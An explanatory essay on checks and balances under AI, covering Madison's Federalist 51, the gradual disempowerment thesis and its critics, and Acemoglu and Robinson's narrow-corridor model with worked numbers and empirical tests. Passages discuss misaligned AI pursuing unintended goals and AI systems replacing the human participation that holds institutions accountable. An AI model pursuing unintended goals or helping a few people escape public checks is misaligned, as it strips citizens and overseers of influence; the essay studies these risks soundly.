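# Countervailing power and the balance between state and society under AI

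## What keeps power in check, and why might AI change that?

A check on power is an actor or arrangement that can refuse, punish or replace someone who holds power. Examples include a court that strikes down a decree, an electorate that can vote a party out, and a customer who can take their money elsewhere. Free societies have usually spread these checks across firms, governments, courts, regions, unions, associations and the press, so that someone who gets past one still faces the others.

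Most people who wrote about the arrangements that keep power in check assumed that humans would work in them as clerks, judges, soldiers and drivers. AI systems now do some of that work, and economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the old checks will still work as AI does more of it.

### Rivalry and dependence

Many checks on power come from rivalry inside one sphere of life. A grocer who doubles his prices loses customers to the grocer across the street, even if neither cares about shoppers. Branches of government restrain one another in much the same way. A legislature can refuse a president money, and a court can refuse to enforce the president's order.

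Rivalry also exists between spheres of society, chiefly business, the state and civil society. Civil society is organised life outside government and business, such as unions, churches, clubs, charities, campaigns and the independent press. A health inspector can shut a restaurant that has rats in its kitchen. If the inspector takes bribes to leave it open, the local newspaper can print the story. The owner would have to buy off both the inspector and the newspaper, which is harder than buying off one because they answer to different bosses and want different things.

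Dependence can check power even without a rival. A bus company cannot run its buses if the drivers stay at home, and a government cannot rule for long if taxpayers stop paying and soldiers ignore orders. How much the drivers can win depends on each side's outside option, which is what it gets if it walks away from the bargain. Drivers who take a year to train have much more bargaining power than drivers the company can replace in a few days.

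Leaders' dependence on other people can restrain them even when nobody refuses to cooperate. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that democratic governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens as well as the official one, because happy and healthy people work better, pay more tax and rebel less. Leaders of large undertakings face a similar pressure, since they have to persuade a great many people that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate.

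Being needed has never been enough by itself to give people leverage. Slaveholders depended entirely on the people they enslaved. By 80,000 Hours' count, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, whose governments also need workers and taxpayers. Being needed gives people leverage only where they can withhold what others need, which usually takes some organisation and some protection by courts, unions or the press.

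### Madison's argument

The best-known account of rivalry as a check on power is *The Federalist 51*, an essay printed in a New York newspaper in February 1788, during the campaign to ratify the United States Constitution. It appeared under the pen name Publius. Alexander Hamilton later claimed it, but the evidence points to James Madison. Madison argued that written rules do not keep the powers of the legislature, the executive and the courts separate. He wanted a design in which each branch, by looking after itself, would keep the others in their places.

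In Madison's design, each branch needs a will of its own, so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. Nor should they rely on the other branches for their pay, because if a legislature can cut a judge's salary whenever it dislikes a ruling, the judge is independent in name only. Officeholders also need constitutional means to resist the other branches, such as a veto, and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. He proposed to do this by joining the officeholder's own interest to the rights of the office, so that a senator who wants influence will defend the Senate. Madison remarked that a people of angels would need no government, and his design does not depend on officeholders having special virtue.

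Madison thought the legislature tends to dominate in a republic, so he proposed splitting it into chambers elected in different ways and strengthening the executive. Federalism added what he called a double security, because the national and state governments would check each other while each also checked itself. He also argued that in a large country with many interests and sects, a majority would seldom unite for an unjust purpose.

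Madison regarded these rivalries among officials as "auxiliary precautions". "A dependence on the people is no doubt the primary controul on the government," he wrote. Rivalry stops any one office from taking over the others, but it does not determine whom the offices serve. Two gangs that divide a city between them can check each other very effectively without benefiting the residents. Madison also considered protecting the weak through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary king. He thought this precarious, because a ruler who owes nothing to the public may side with the oppressors as easily as with their victims, or turn on both.

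Madison's scheme works only if officials care about their offices and those offices ultimately depend on voters. AI affects both conditions. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, has no salary to lose and never stands for re-election. Where agents do the work of an office, only the people who still direct them have the motive Madison counted on.

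### What AI agents do now

Governments have started to give AI agents administrative work. *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* (Konkel, 2026) reported in September that nearly 200 agents were already running autonomously at the agency, which supplies the US armed forces. The United Arab Emirates has promised the most. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, said that half of all government sectors, services and operations would move to agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers on how quickly they adopt the change, according to *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* (Dubai Media Office). Dubai Media Office later announced that the first four agents handle procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. By late November the cabinet had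 approved a full strategy, and *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported 17 technology partners and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees.

Officials disagree about how closely people should watch AI systems. At a Washington conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop because of cuts to staff and contracts. His conditions were that agents have minimal privileges and that the agency monitor its networks continuously (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, wanted to keep people in the loop and compared careless use of AI to giving a child a gun.

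Firms use AI widely but have so far reported little effect on jobs. In the Census Bureau's October figures, 40.7% of American firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in some business function within the previous two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. This figure is higher, probably because they asked a different question of a different set of firms. Nine in ten of those executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% on average, while employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked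 firms whether AI had changed their headcount, and 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

These surveys cover chatbots as well as agents, and their questions about jobs were asked no later than early 2026, so they miss what firms have since done with newer systems. Still, they are fairly strong evidence that employers needed people about as much last winter as before, so the worry about dependence is mostly about the future.

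### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) published the fullest statement of that worry in January 2025 and presented a version of it at a machine-learning conference that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces their part in each, without a sudden takeover by hostile machines.

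Their argument distinguishes two kinds of human control over institutions. People exercise explicit control by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicit control because institutions cannot function without their participation. An army that needs willing recruits and a firm that needs skilled staff have to take some account of what those people want, whatever the law says. On this argument, as AI takes over labour and thinking, implicit control fades first because it rested on that need alone. Explicit control may weaken too. Meanwhile, institutions whose incentives already diverge from what people want can use AI to pursue those incentives harder.

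Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence to spread, because economic power shapes politics and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. If firms replace much of their workforce, people who can no longer bargain at work will turn to the state for support. But if AI companies pay most of the taxes by then, the government no longer has a selfish reason to look after everyone else, as 80,000 Hours also notes. Citizens can still try to shame the government through public opinion, but AI systems may by then produce much of what people read and watch. In a follow-up, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Jan Kulveit compared the usual reassurances to a shell game. Economists trust the state to step in, and others trust culture to discipline the state. Each hope is reasonable alone, but all of these systems are coming to rely less on people at the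 same time, and each rescue puts more strain on the system that steps in.

The economist Tyler Cowen found the argument clever but unconvincing. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he observed that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way. He saw no reason to think that AIs would either. He thought American and Chinese systems were unlikely to collude and noted that cheap copies of leading models were already spreading, so he considered "checks and balances forever" the likelier outcome. This is a good reply to the fear that AIs will conspire, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't depend on a conspiracy. Every firm and ministry can stop needing people for its own reasons while competing as hard as ever.

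Tom Davidson raises a more basic objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, and that automation would remove this constraint. But he thinks the most convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on a more familiar disaster, either misaligned AI, which pursues goals nobody intended to give it, or a small group of humans ending up with the power. If AI does what its owners want and most people own some of it, they can live on the returns, get good advice from AI and keep voting.

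The main question is whether formal ownership and authority still give people real influence once nobody needs those people. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, a pensioner who loses his pension cannot earn more, so he depends on the state continuing to enforce his claim. The British monarch is a suggestive case, because officials still collect taxes in the King's name but he has no say in how they spend the money. However, English kings lost their powers through a civil war, a beheading and a forced change of ruler, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss of influence. No economy has yet run without mass human labour, so history cannot settle the question.

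The dispute matters less for checks than one might expect, because Davidson's second route, in which a few people take the power for themselves, is itself a failure of checks. That route is not inevitable. 80,000 Hours ranks it among the world's most pressing problems but also lists forces that work against it. Cheaper ways to improve models could put equally strong AI in many more hands, and AI could make it easier for large numbers of people to work out and express what they want.

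### How a check can fail

Two theories bear on whether people could regain lost leverage. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that when a buyer or seller becomes powerful, the other side of the market tends to organise in response, as workers did by forming unions against large employers. He called this countervailing power, and he wanted the government to help the weaker side when it could not organise on its own. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty lasts only inside a narrow corridor, where state and society are roughly equal in strength and each grows stronger by contending with the other. Outside the corridor, they expect either a state that dominates society or a society that keeps its state weak.

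Judging whether a check on power could recover requires first knowing what has gone wrong with it. A weakened check still serves people's interests but can do less for them. For example, a union whose employer can give half the work to AI agents still bargains for its members, but with less leverage.

A check on power is captured when the power it should restrain comes to control it. 80,000 Hours imagines a government council that oversees AI development but relies on the systems of one company, Apex. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models forecast a collapse and the attempt is dropped, though the council keeps all its formal authority.

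Institutions can also keep checking each other independently but stop acting for people. Two ministries run largely by AI agents might still audit each other's books and block each other's plans. Both could be strong, with neither captured by the other. But if neither needs citizens' work, taxes or consent, they will fight over budgets and jurisdiction, and a citizen with a grievance will have no more influence over one than over the other. This is close to the authority independent of society that Madison distrusted, but divided between two institutions. Judged by its vetoes, lawsuits and audits, the system would look healthy, and Cowen's prediction would have come true. To tell it from a working system, an observer would have to find out what happens to an agency that ignores the public entirely.

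## How do a state and its society keep each other in balance?

A government agency can ignore the public without consequences unless people can organise well enough to impose them. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and James Robinson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, built a theory of liberty on this point in their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They compare two kinds of strength. State capacity is a government's ability to tax, administer, enforce laws and provide services throughout its territory. Societal capacity is citizens' ability to organise and act together, including against the state.

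### Four kinds of state

The book takes the term "Leviathan" from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher who argued that people need a powerful ruler to protect them from one another. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that people need a state, but they think a Leviathan can do as much harm as the neighbours it restrains.

In *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call a state that dominates its society a despotic Leviathan. Their leading example is China, where the state can carry out enormous projects and citizens have few ways to refuse it. They call the lack of a central government, or the presence of hardly any, an absent Leviathan. The Tiv of Nigeria traditionally had no central state, and their customs stopped anyone from becoming powerful enough to create one. People in such societies are not free either, because custom can dictate whom they marry and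 what work they do, a constraint the book calls the cage of norms. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted the cage of norms among the most serious arguments against anarchy, though it also listed problems with the book.

A shackled Leviathan is a strong state facing a society strong enough to restrain it, as in Britain or the United States. A paper Leviathan has the ministries and constitution of a modern state but delivers little and is accountable to nobody. The examples in *The Narrow Corridor* include Colombia and Argentina. Politicians in such countries have reasons to keep the state weak, since a professional civil service would leave them fewer jobs to hand out and might give citizens something to organise around.

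Acemoglu and Robinson picture this balance as a map, with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's on the vertical one. The corridor runs diagonally up the middle, with despotism above it and statelessness below. A country has to keep moving to stay inside, and Acemoglu and Robinson name this race between state and society after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. When a government takes on new tasks, people need new ways to watch it, and once they have organised, they ask the government to do more.

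Britain in the 1830s shows state and society gaining power in competition with each other. Within a decade Parliament created London's police force, factory inspectors and a national system of poor relief. Over the same years, political unions won the vote for many middle-class men, and the Chartists began to demand it for working men too. Acemoglu described this kind of history to MIT News as a "messy process of society mobilizing, people defending their own liberties".

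### A contest between two players

In *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2022) turned the central claim into a mathematical model. They released an early version, *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, in 2017, before the book.

The model has two players. The elite control the state, and everyone else makes up society. Society's capacity x and the state's capacity s both lie between 0 and 1. The two sides fight, and the winner takes everything the country produces. The fight could be an election, a wave of strikes or a civil war. In the simplest version, the country's output is always 1.

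The elite win if s ≥ x + σ, where σ is luck, a random number equally likely to favour either side. If H is the cumulative distribution function of σ, the elite win with probability H(s − x) and society wins with probability H(x − s), so each side wins half the time when they are equally strong.

Either side can improve its odds by investing in capacity. The elite might train tax inspectors, and citizens might found a union. Capacity declines at a constant rate δ as inspectors retire and union members leave, so a side that invests less than δ becomes weaker.

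How much a side invests depends on how much a little extra capacity would raise its chance of winning. This is the slope of H, written h. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that h is highest when the sides are equally strong and falls as the gap widens, whichever side is ahead. In a football match, another goal greatly changes either team's chance of winning at 1–1 but barely changes it at 6–0, so both the leaders and the losers relax.

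Each side weighs this benefit against the cost of investing. Society's cost of investing at rate i is c_x(i), and the marginal cost c_x′(i) is the cost of the last bit of investment. When society's capacity x is below a threshold γ_x, each unit of investment costs an extra γ_x − x, so capacity is hardest to build for a side that has little. The state faces the same kind of penalty when its capacity is below γ_s.

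The paper uses British history to justify the thresholds. Before an excise tax could work, the government had to train, pay, supervise and station collectors all over the country, but raising more money through them afterwards cost comparatively little. Popular protest developed in a similar way. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly found that protests in the mid-eighteenth century were mostly about local people and issues, but that by 1833 people were running national campaigns, often through associations founded for a single purpose. Later campaigners could copy or join these associations.

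A side keeps investing until the last unit costs as much as it is worth. For society this means:

h(x − s) = c_x′(i) + max{γ_x − x, 0}

Solving for i and subtracting the wear δ gives the rate at which society's capacity grows or shrinks:

dx/dt = max{(c_x′)⁻¹(h(x − s) − max{γ_x − x, 0}), 0} − δ

The term (c_x′)⁻¹ converts a marginal cost back into the amount of investment that has that cost. The outer max keeps investment from going below zero. The state's capacity follows the same rule with its own costs:

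ds/dt = max{(c_s′)⁻¹(h(s − x) − max{γ_s − s, 0}), 0} − δ

Under the paper's assumptions about costs, three outcomes are stable, so a country near one of them will move towards it. In the inclusive state, society's capacity x and the state's capacity s both reach 1. In the despotic state, society's capacity falls to 0 and the state's settles somewhere between γ_s and 1. In the weak state, the state's capacity falls to 0 and society's settles between γ_x and 1. These outcomes match the book's shackled, despotic and absent Leviathans, but none matches its paper Leviathan.

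### A numerical example

Suppose h(z) = 1 − |z|, so extra capacity is worth most when the gap z is zero and nothing when the gap is 1. Let society's marginal cost be 0.2 + 2i and the state's 0.2 + 1.9i, with both thresholds at 0.35 and δ at 0.1. The state's costs are slightly lower because the paper rules out exact ties.

If society's capacity starts at 0.5 and the state's at 0.6, the gap is 0.1, so h is 0.9. Society invests until 0.2 + 2i equals 0.9, which gives i = 0.35. After subtracting 0.1 for wear, its capacity grows at a rate of 0.25. The same calculation gives a rate of about 0.27 for the state. Both grow and the gap stays small, so both keep investing. The state reaches the ceiling of 1 after about 1.5 units of time, and society reaches it after about 2.

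If society starts at 0.2 and the state at 0.8, the gap is 0.6, so h is only 0.4. Because society is also below its threshold, a penalty of 0.15 applies to every unit it invests. It invests only 0.025, less than the 0.1 it loses to wear, so it shrinks. The state grows slightly at first, but as society weakens, the elite have less and less to gain from further investment, and the state begins to shrink as well.

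Society's power reaches 0 after about two units of time. The state stops shrinking when the elite's marginal benefit from state capacity, 1 − s, equals the marginal cost of replacing what wears out. Replacing 0.1 has a marginal cost of 0.2 + 0.19 = 0.39, so the state settles at a capacity of s = 0.61.

The despotic state therefore ends up weaker than it began, and much weaker than the inclusive one. The elite have stopped investing in strength they no longer need at home. Their chance of winning a fight with society was 92% when the state's strength was 0.8 and society's was 0.2, and it is still 92% at 0.61 against 0.

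One weak point of this result is that the players care only about the present fight. Acemoglu and Robinson also solved the model with players who look ahead, and found the same three outcomes if the players are impatient enough. If they are very patient, every country ends up inclusive, wherever it starts, because far-sighted citizens would build up their capacity even when it gave them little immediate help. Acemoglu and Robinson defend impatience as realistic, since ruling families die out and states lose wars.

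The model's other weak point is that the elite have no enemy except their own society. A despot with dangerous neighbours has good reason to keep building the state's capacity, however docile his subjects. The paper treats war as a sudden boost to that capacity, which is easier to model than a century of hostile neighbours but less like what most rulers have faced.

### War in Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

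Tilly also wrote the best-known summary of how states form: "War made the state, and the state made war." In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, war strengthens the state in the long run only if the state has the right starting conditions. They illustrate this with three European cases that they think began with fairly similar conditions and ended up very different.

Swiss people who disliked central authority accepted more of it because they needed a common army, and they kept their local assemblies. In 1291 men from the valleys of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore an oath to help one another and settle their own disputes. Their charter rejected any judge who had bought his office or came from outside the valleys, which undercut the judges of the Habsburg dukes. The Habsburgs tried to restore control by force and lost at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. Delegates from the cantons began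 to meet regularly after 1415.

Brandenburg-Prussia also had representative assemblies, called the Estates. The Thirty Years War may have killed half of Brandenburg's people, and the ruler, Frederick William, wanted money for a stronger army. In 1653 the Estates granted him 530,000 thalers over six years. He exempted the nobles from taxes, and in return he got to collect the money himself, which gave him the beginnings of a bureaucracy. He then taxed without consent and took away the Estates' militias. When the Estates tried to resist together, his officials intimidated or arrested their leaders. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters.

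Montenegro's clans lived under a bishop who could not compel them to do anything. When Bishop Njegoš tried to create a senate and a guard in the 1840s, two clans revolted. His successor Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, and three clans declared independence. A member of one of those clans assassinated him in 1860. Constant war with the Ottomans pushed the clans to cooperate more, but never enough to produce a state.

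The numerical example can reproduce all three histories, assuming war adds 0.3 to the state's capacity in each country. The starting numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| Resembles | Society at the start | State without war | Outcome | State with war | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.5 | 0.05 | weak | 0.35 | inclusive |
| Prussia | 0.2 | 0.5 | inclusive | 0.8 | despotic |
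| Montenegro | 0.9 | 0 | weak | 0.3 | weak |

The same push creates a capable state in the first country, ruins the second country's prospects, and has no lasting effect in the third. This is the most useful idea in the theory, because it explains why historians can find examples for and against almost any claim that war, trade or geography builds states.

Shocks can also come from domestic politics. Miller and Zissimos, in *Populism and the narrow corridor of liberty and justice*, worry that populist responses to real grievances could push a country out of the corridor. They conclude that checks and balances can help keep it inside, provided established politicians deal with the grievances.

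The evidence for the three cases is weaker than the narrative suggests. To show that the Swiss state ended up more capable than the Prussian one, Acemoglu and Robinson compare taxes around 1860. Prussia collected about 5% of national income. The Swiss central government collected 1.8%, but cantons levied most Swiss taxes, and the paper's sources contain no total for them. The paper uses the modern ratio of local to federal taxes to put the Swiss total at about 10%, which implies that cantons and communes raised over four times as much as the central government. That is possible, but the ranking depends on this estimate. Taxes are also only one measure of state capacity, and a comparison of armies would probably have put Prussia well ahead.

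The starting points are equally uncertain. The paper says only that it is "plausible to believe" that Prussia began in or near the region that leads to an inclusive state. If it did not, the war was not what kept Prussia from becoming one.

### What happens when researchers measure the corridor

In *The Expansive Corridor*, Murphy and O'Reilly (2023) ran the most direct statistical test of this theory. They traced the strength of state and society in each country over time to see whether a balance between the two predicted improvement in both, and found "very little evidence in favour" of the theory.

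Their data came from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project in which experts rate countries' political institutions for each year back to 1789. They built their measure of the state from ratings of the rule of law, control of territory, impartial administration and whether public spending benefits everyone or only favoured groups. For society, they used a rating of how widely people take part in civic organisations.

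*Analyzing Developmental Paths with Respect to the Narrow Corridor* (Hanioğlu and Yücel, 2023) repeated the exercise for 48 countries between 1855 and 2015. It divided the corridor into a weak part, where both ratings were below average, and a strong part. Almost every country improved on both ratings, whether it began inside or outside the corridor. No country that began outside moved much closer to either axis, although the model predicts that the losing side will dwindle to nothing.

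Hanioğlu and Yücel also counted how often countries moved from one region to another over ten years. Countries in the weak part of the corridor reached the strong part about 10% of the time and dropped out of the corridor about 25% of the time. Countries where the state dominated reached the strong part 16% of the time, and those where society dominated did so 9% of the time. They conclude that a developing country has better prospects outside the corridor than in its weak part, but that is true only of countries with dominant states.

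The basic model has trouble when state and society are both weak. In the numerical example, two sides that both start at 0.1 climb to 1 because they are perfectly matched. Real countries with a weak state and a weak society often get stuck or fall out of balance, as the book's account of paper Leviathans would suggest. Acemoglu and Robinson foresaw this, and an appendix to their paper contains a version of the model that fits the data better, in which the inclusive state becomes possible only after both sides have passed a minimum level.

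The general improvement is easier to explain away. Between 1855 and 2015 most of the world acquired schools, civil services and political parties, and a trend that strong could hide the effect of the corridor. The rule of law also seems a doubtful part of a measure of state strength, because it reflects both what the state can do and how well others restrain it. A country that restrained its government would therefore score higher on both axes.

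Some evidence does support the half of the Red Queen race in which society's strength improves the state. *The role of civic participation in fostering impartial bureaucracy*, a statistical study of more than 160 countries after the Second World War, strongly supports the idea that a lively civic life is a precondition for an impartial bureaucracy. The study doesn't show that a strong state also improves society, or that the balance between the two matters.

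Songhori (July 2026) tried a cheaper way to measure the two axes in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*. He asked four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, to score the power of state and society from 0 to 10 in 12 countries, usually decade by decade. For each period, a model first listed the main events and trends, then scored state and society using a fixed guide and its own earlier scores. The exercise cost about $15.

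Most of the resulting paths matched the book's account. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout, while China and Iran left it for state dominance after their revolutions. Chile left with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. Zambia was the only clear exception. Songhori expected it to be a paper Leviathan, but the models placed it inside the corridor, probably because the country has changed governments peacefully since 1991.

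He then compared the scores from Claude Opus 4.8 with V-Dem's ratings, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On the society axis they agreed well in most countries, with correlations of 0.89 for China, 0.87 for France and 0.70 for Britain. The correlation for the United States was −0.10, largely because V-Dem rates American civil society as high throughout, leaving little variation to match. Long-run trends can inflate correlations, so he also compared the changes from one period to the next. The society scores still agreed in most countries, though less closely.

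On the state axis, changes in the models' scores hardly matched changes in V-Dem's rating. The correlations were between −0.33 and 0.24 in eight of the 12 countries and somewhat higher in Chile, Colombia and India. Somalia's was 0.79, but it was based on only six periods. Songhori attributes the poor match to V-Dem's rating, which covers control of territory and so barely changes in a settled country, while the models were scoring something wider that included taxation and administration. V-Dem already rated Iran near the top of the scale in the 1880s, even though its government had little administrative reach.

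The four models agreed fairly well about when countries moved, and translating the prompts into five other languages made little difference. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since the models trained on much of the same text, almost certainly including V-Dem. They had probably learned the theory too. When Claude Opus 4.8 listed the events of the 1830s in Britain, it noted that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as an example of life in the corridor. The atlas is therefore better evidence of how scholars usually describe these countries than of whether the theory is true.

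### What critics object to

The measurement problem begins in the book. A writer at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, criticizes it for treating state capacity loosely, as little more than a state's ability to achieve its aims. Most researchers list particular abilities, such as raising taxes, keeping order and providing public goods. A state can be good at one and bad at another, which makes it unclear where that state belongs on the map.

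Surdea-Hernea (2022), in *Book review The Narrow Corridor*, makes a related complaint about the paper Leviathan, the category for countries where state and society are both weak. He argues that Acemoglu and Robinson added the category to patch the theory when it did not fit. The formal model supports his argument, since it has no stable outcome in which both sides stay weak. Acemoglu and Robinson could repair the model by setting minimum levels, as the appendix shows, but they would then need to say where the minimum lies before they look at a country's history.

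Critics also suspect that the theory relies on hindsight. If small differences at the start determine the outcome, anyone who knows how Prussia and Switzerland turned out can find a difference that fits. Wang, in *State-in-Society 2.0*, objects that the approach leaves too little room for what happens later. Describing China as a state that has dominated society without interruption since the Qin dynasty, more than two thousand years ago, leaves out most of the turning points that interest historians.

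Acemoglu and Robinson have a decent reply, because their paper makes predictions that could fail. It predicts that the most capable states in the long run are those that began with middling strength relative to society. It also predicts that the longer a country spends under despotism, the harder it is to escape, so they expect no smooth path to democracy in China. Researchers can also sometimes observe a country's starting point independently of its outcome. In his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), Acemoglu returns to Costa Rica and Guatemala, which belonged to the same colonial kingdom. Differences in farm size and in the size of the indigenous population, which predate independence, help explain why Guatemala became much more repressive. He argues that such differences matter most in times of disruption, and he counts the present, with its decisions about AI, as one of those times.

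South Korea is a harder case for the corridor theory. In Hanioğlu and Yücel's data, it spent more than half its time above the corridor, with the state dominant, and later entered the strong part of the corridor. A defender could say that Korean students and workers kept organising under the dictators, so society was never as weak as it was rated. That may well be right, but the defence is convincing only if someone can measure society's strength without looking at whether it won.

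The economist Dixit (2021), in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive*, admires the range of Acemoglu and Robinson's book but wants them to examine the conflicts within the state and within society. Wang goes further and doubts that state and society are separate rivals. Officials have families, home towns and business partners, and local notables often do the state's work. He argues instead that the social networks connecting elites to the rest of society shape a state's strength and form.

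Firms are the most awkward omission from a model with only two players. A firm has to count as part of the elite that runs the state or as part of the society that resists it, but a large firm can be both. A railway company that pays for a senator's campaign is helping to run the state. If it then sues the government over a safety rule, it is restraining the state, though not obviously on anyone else's behalf.

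Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that the wider framework behind the book already allows for this. In that framework, as the Nobel lecture sets it out, political institutions determine who has formal power, while the distribution of wealth and other resources determines which groups can organise, sway legislators or threaten violence. A rich firm therefore has plenty of power whatever the constitution says. The answer is sound, but it abandons the two-axis map. If firms had a capacity of their own, the contest would have three sides, and any two could join forces against the third. The two-player model doesn't show that a balance would then be stable.

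## In which direction could AI push that balance?

Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not include AI, but it can still support a thought experiment in which AI suddenly makes a government more capable, much as war did in the Swiss and Prussian cases. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how strong any real state or society is on the model's scale, or how much AI adds to either. The experiment shows what the theory implies about AI and is not a forecast.

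### Which countries could absorb the shock?

Two hypothetical countries both have a state capacity of 0.6. Citizens are well organised in one, with a societal capacity of 0.5, and poorly organised in the other, at 0.3. With the costs and thresholds of the numerical example, both countries are moving towards the inclusive state.

If AI adds 0.3 to the state's capacity in each country, the gap between state and society in the well-organised country grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Citizens there have less to gain from investing, but they still build capacity faster than it wears out. Society still reaches full strength, but it takes about 3.2 units of time instead of about 2.

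In the poorly organised country, the gap grows to 0.6. Society is also below its threshold of 0.35, which adds 0.05 to the cost of every unit it invests. It invests 0.075 and loses 0.1 to wear, so it shrinks and eventually disappears. The state ends up at 0.61, barely above the 0.6 it had before AI. If AI adds 0.3 to both sides instead, the gap stays at 0.3, society rises above its threshold and the country stays on the same path.

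| Country | Change from AI | Society after the change | State after the change | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well organised | state +0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | inclusive |
| Well organised | state +0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | inclusive |
| Well organised | society −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | despotic |
| Poorly organised | state +0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | inclusive |
| Poorly organised | state +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | despotic |
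| Poorly organised | both +0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | inclusive |

The outcome depends on the gap that the boost leaves between state and society and on whether society is above its threshold. It depends little on the size of the boost alone. The well-organised country can withstand a boost of 0.4, which lifts its state to the ceiling, while a boost of 0.3 ruins the poorly organised one. A society at 0.4 can keep up with a state at 0.95, but a society at 0.3 loses to a state at 0.85, even though the gap is 0.55 in both cases.

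In the model, no single boost to the state's power can tip the well-organised country into despotism, but the country does tip if AI reduces society's power by 0.3. A country that worries only about AI strengthening its government could therefore overlook this risk.

### What AI might change, and how anyone could tell

Representing AI as a sudden jump is crude, because AI could also change how the state and society build and lose capacity. Most obviously, it could make capacity cheaper to build. If software can read tax returns, for example, a government can expand its tax office cheaply. A falling cost per audit or benefit decision would be evidence of this, but it would need to be compared with what it costs citizens' groups to do things like bring a lawsuit or request public records. If both costs fall together, the balance may hardly move.

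Easier analysis does not always make a state more capable. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a field test in which a model identified fraudulent firms, and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department had no clear process for acting on the model's warnings, so it followed them up late and inconsistently. Researchers should therefore count completed enforcement, because accurate predictions may not lead to any.

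AI could also lower the threshold below which organising is especially hard. Acemoglu and Robinson draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. She found that groups lack capacity when their members cannot communicate, have no way to develop trust and see no common future. AI can translate messages and do the paperwork for ten volunteers, but it is less clear that it can make them trust one another, and large numbers of fake members could make trust harder. If AI does lower the threshold, new groups with little money and no staff should start to win cases or change policies, and they should last.

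The third quantity is the rate at which each side loses capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson gave both sides the same rate to keep the notation simple, and noted that the rates could differ. AI might well make them differ. Software agents do not retire, so a state that uses them may lose capacity more slowly, while society may lose it faster if people no longer have workplaces where they can meet and organise. A good indicator would be how many members associations lose each year in heavily automated industries compared with others.

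Suppose society's wear doubles to 0.2 in the well-organised country while the state's stays at 0.1. Neither this change nor a boost of 0.3 to the state tips the country into despotism on its own, but the two together do. Studying each effect separately would therefore make both look harmless.

### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier applied the idea of the narrow corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government that used it for surveillance and control could become despotic. If AI spreads through private hands faster than through government, the state could lose legitimacy and the ability to govern, and become an absent Leviathan.

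They expect these changes to work partly through officials' discretion. Many rules are tolerable because nobody enforces them every time. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall a self-driving feature that rolled through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, whom police usually leave alone when the junction is empty. Once monitoring is cheap, a government could punish every small lapse. More capable software could also make enforcement fairer. The US tax authority audits many people who claim a credit for low earners because its rule-based software can handle their simple returns. Better AI could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

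AI could also leave fewer people in control of a bureaucracy. Bullock and colleagues expect more agencies in which software makes the decisions and few officials deal with the public. Unless someone deliberately builds in ways for others to contribute, a handful of people will control such an agency. Orders that once needed the cooperation of thousands of clerks would then need the cooperation of only those few people.

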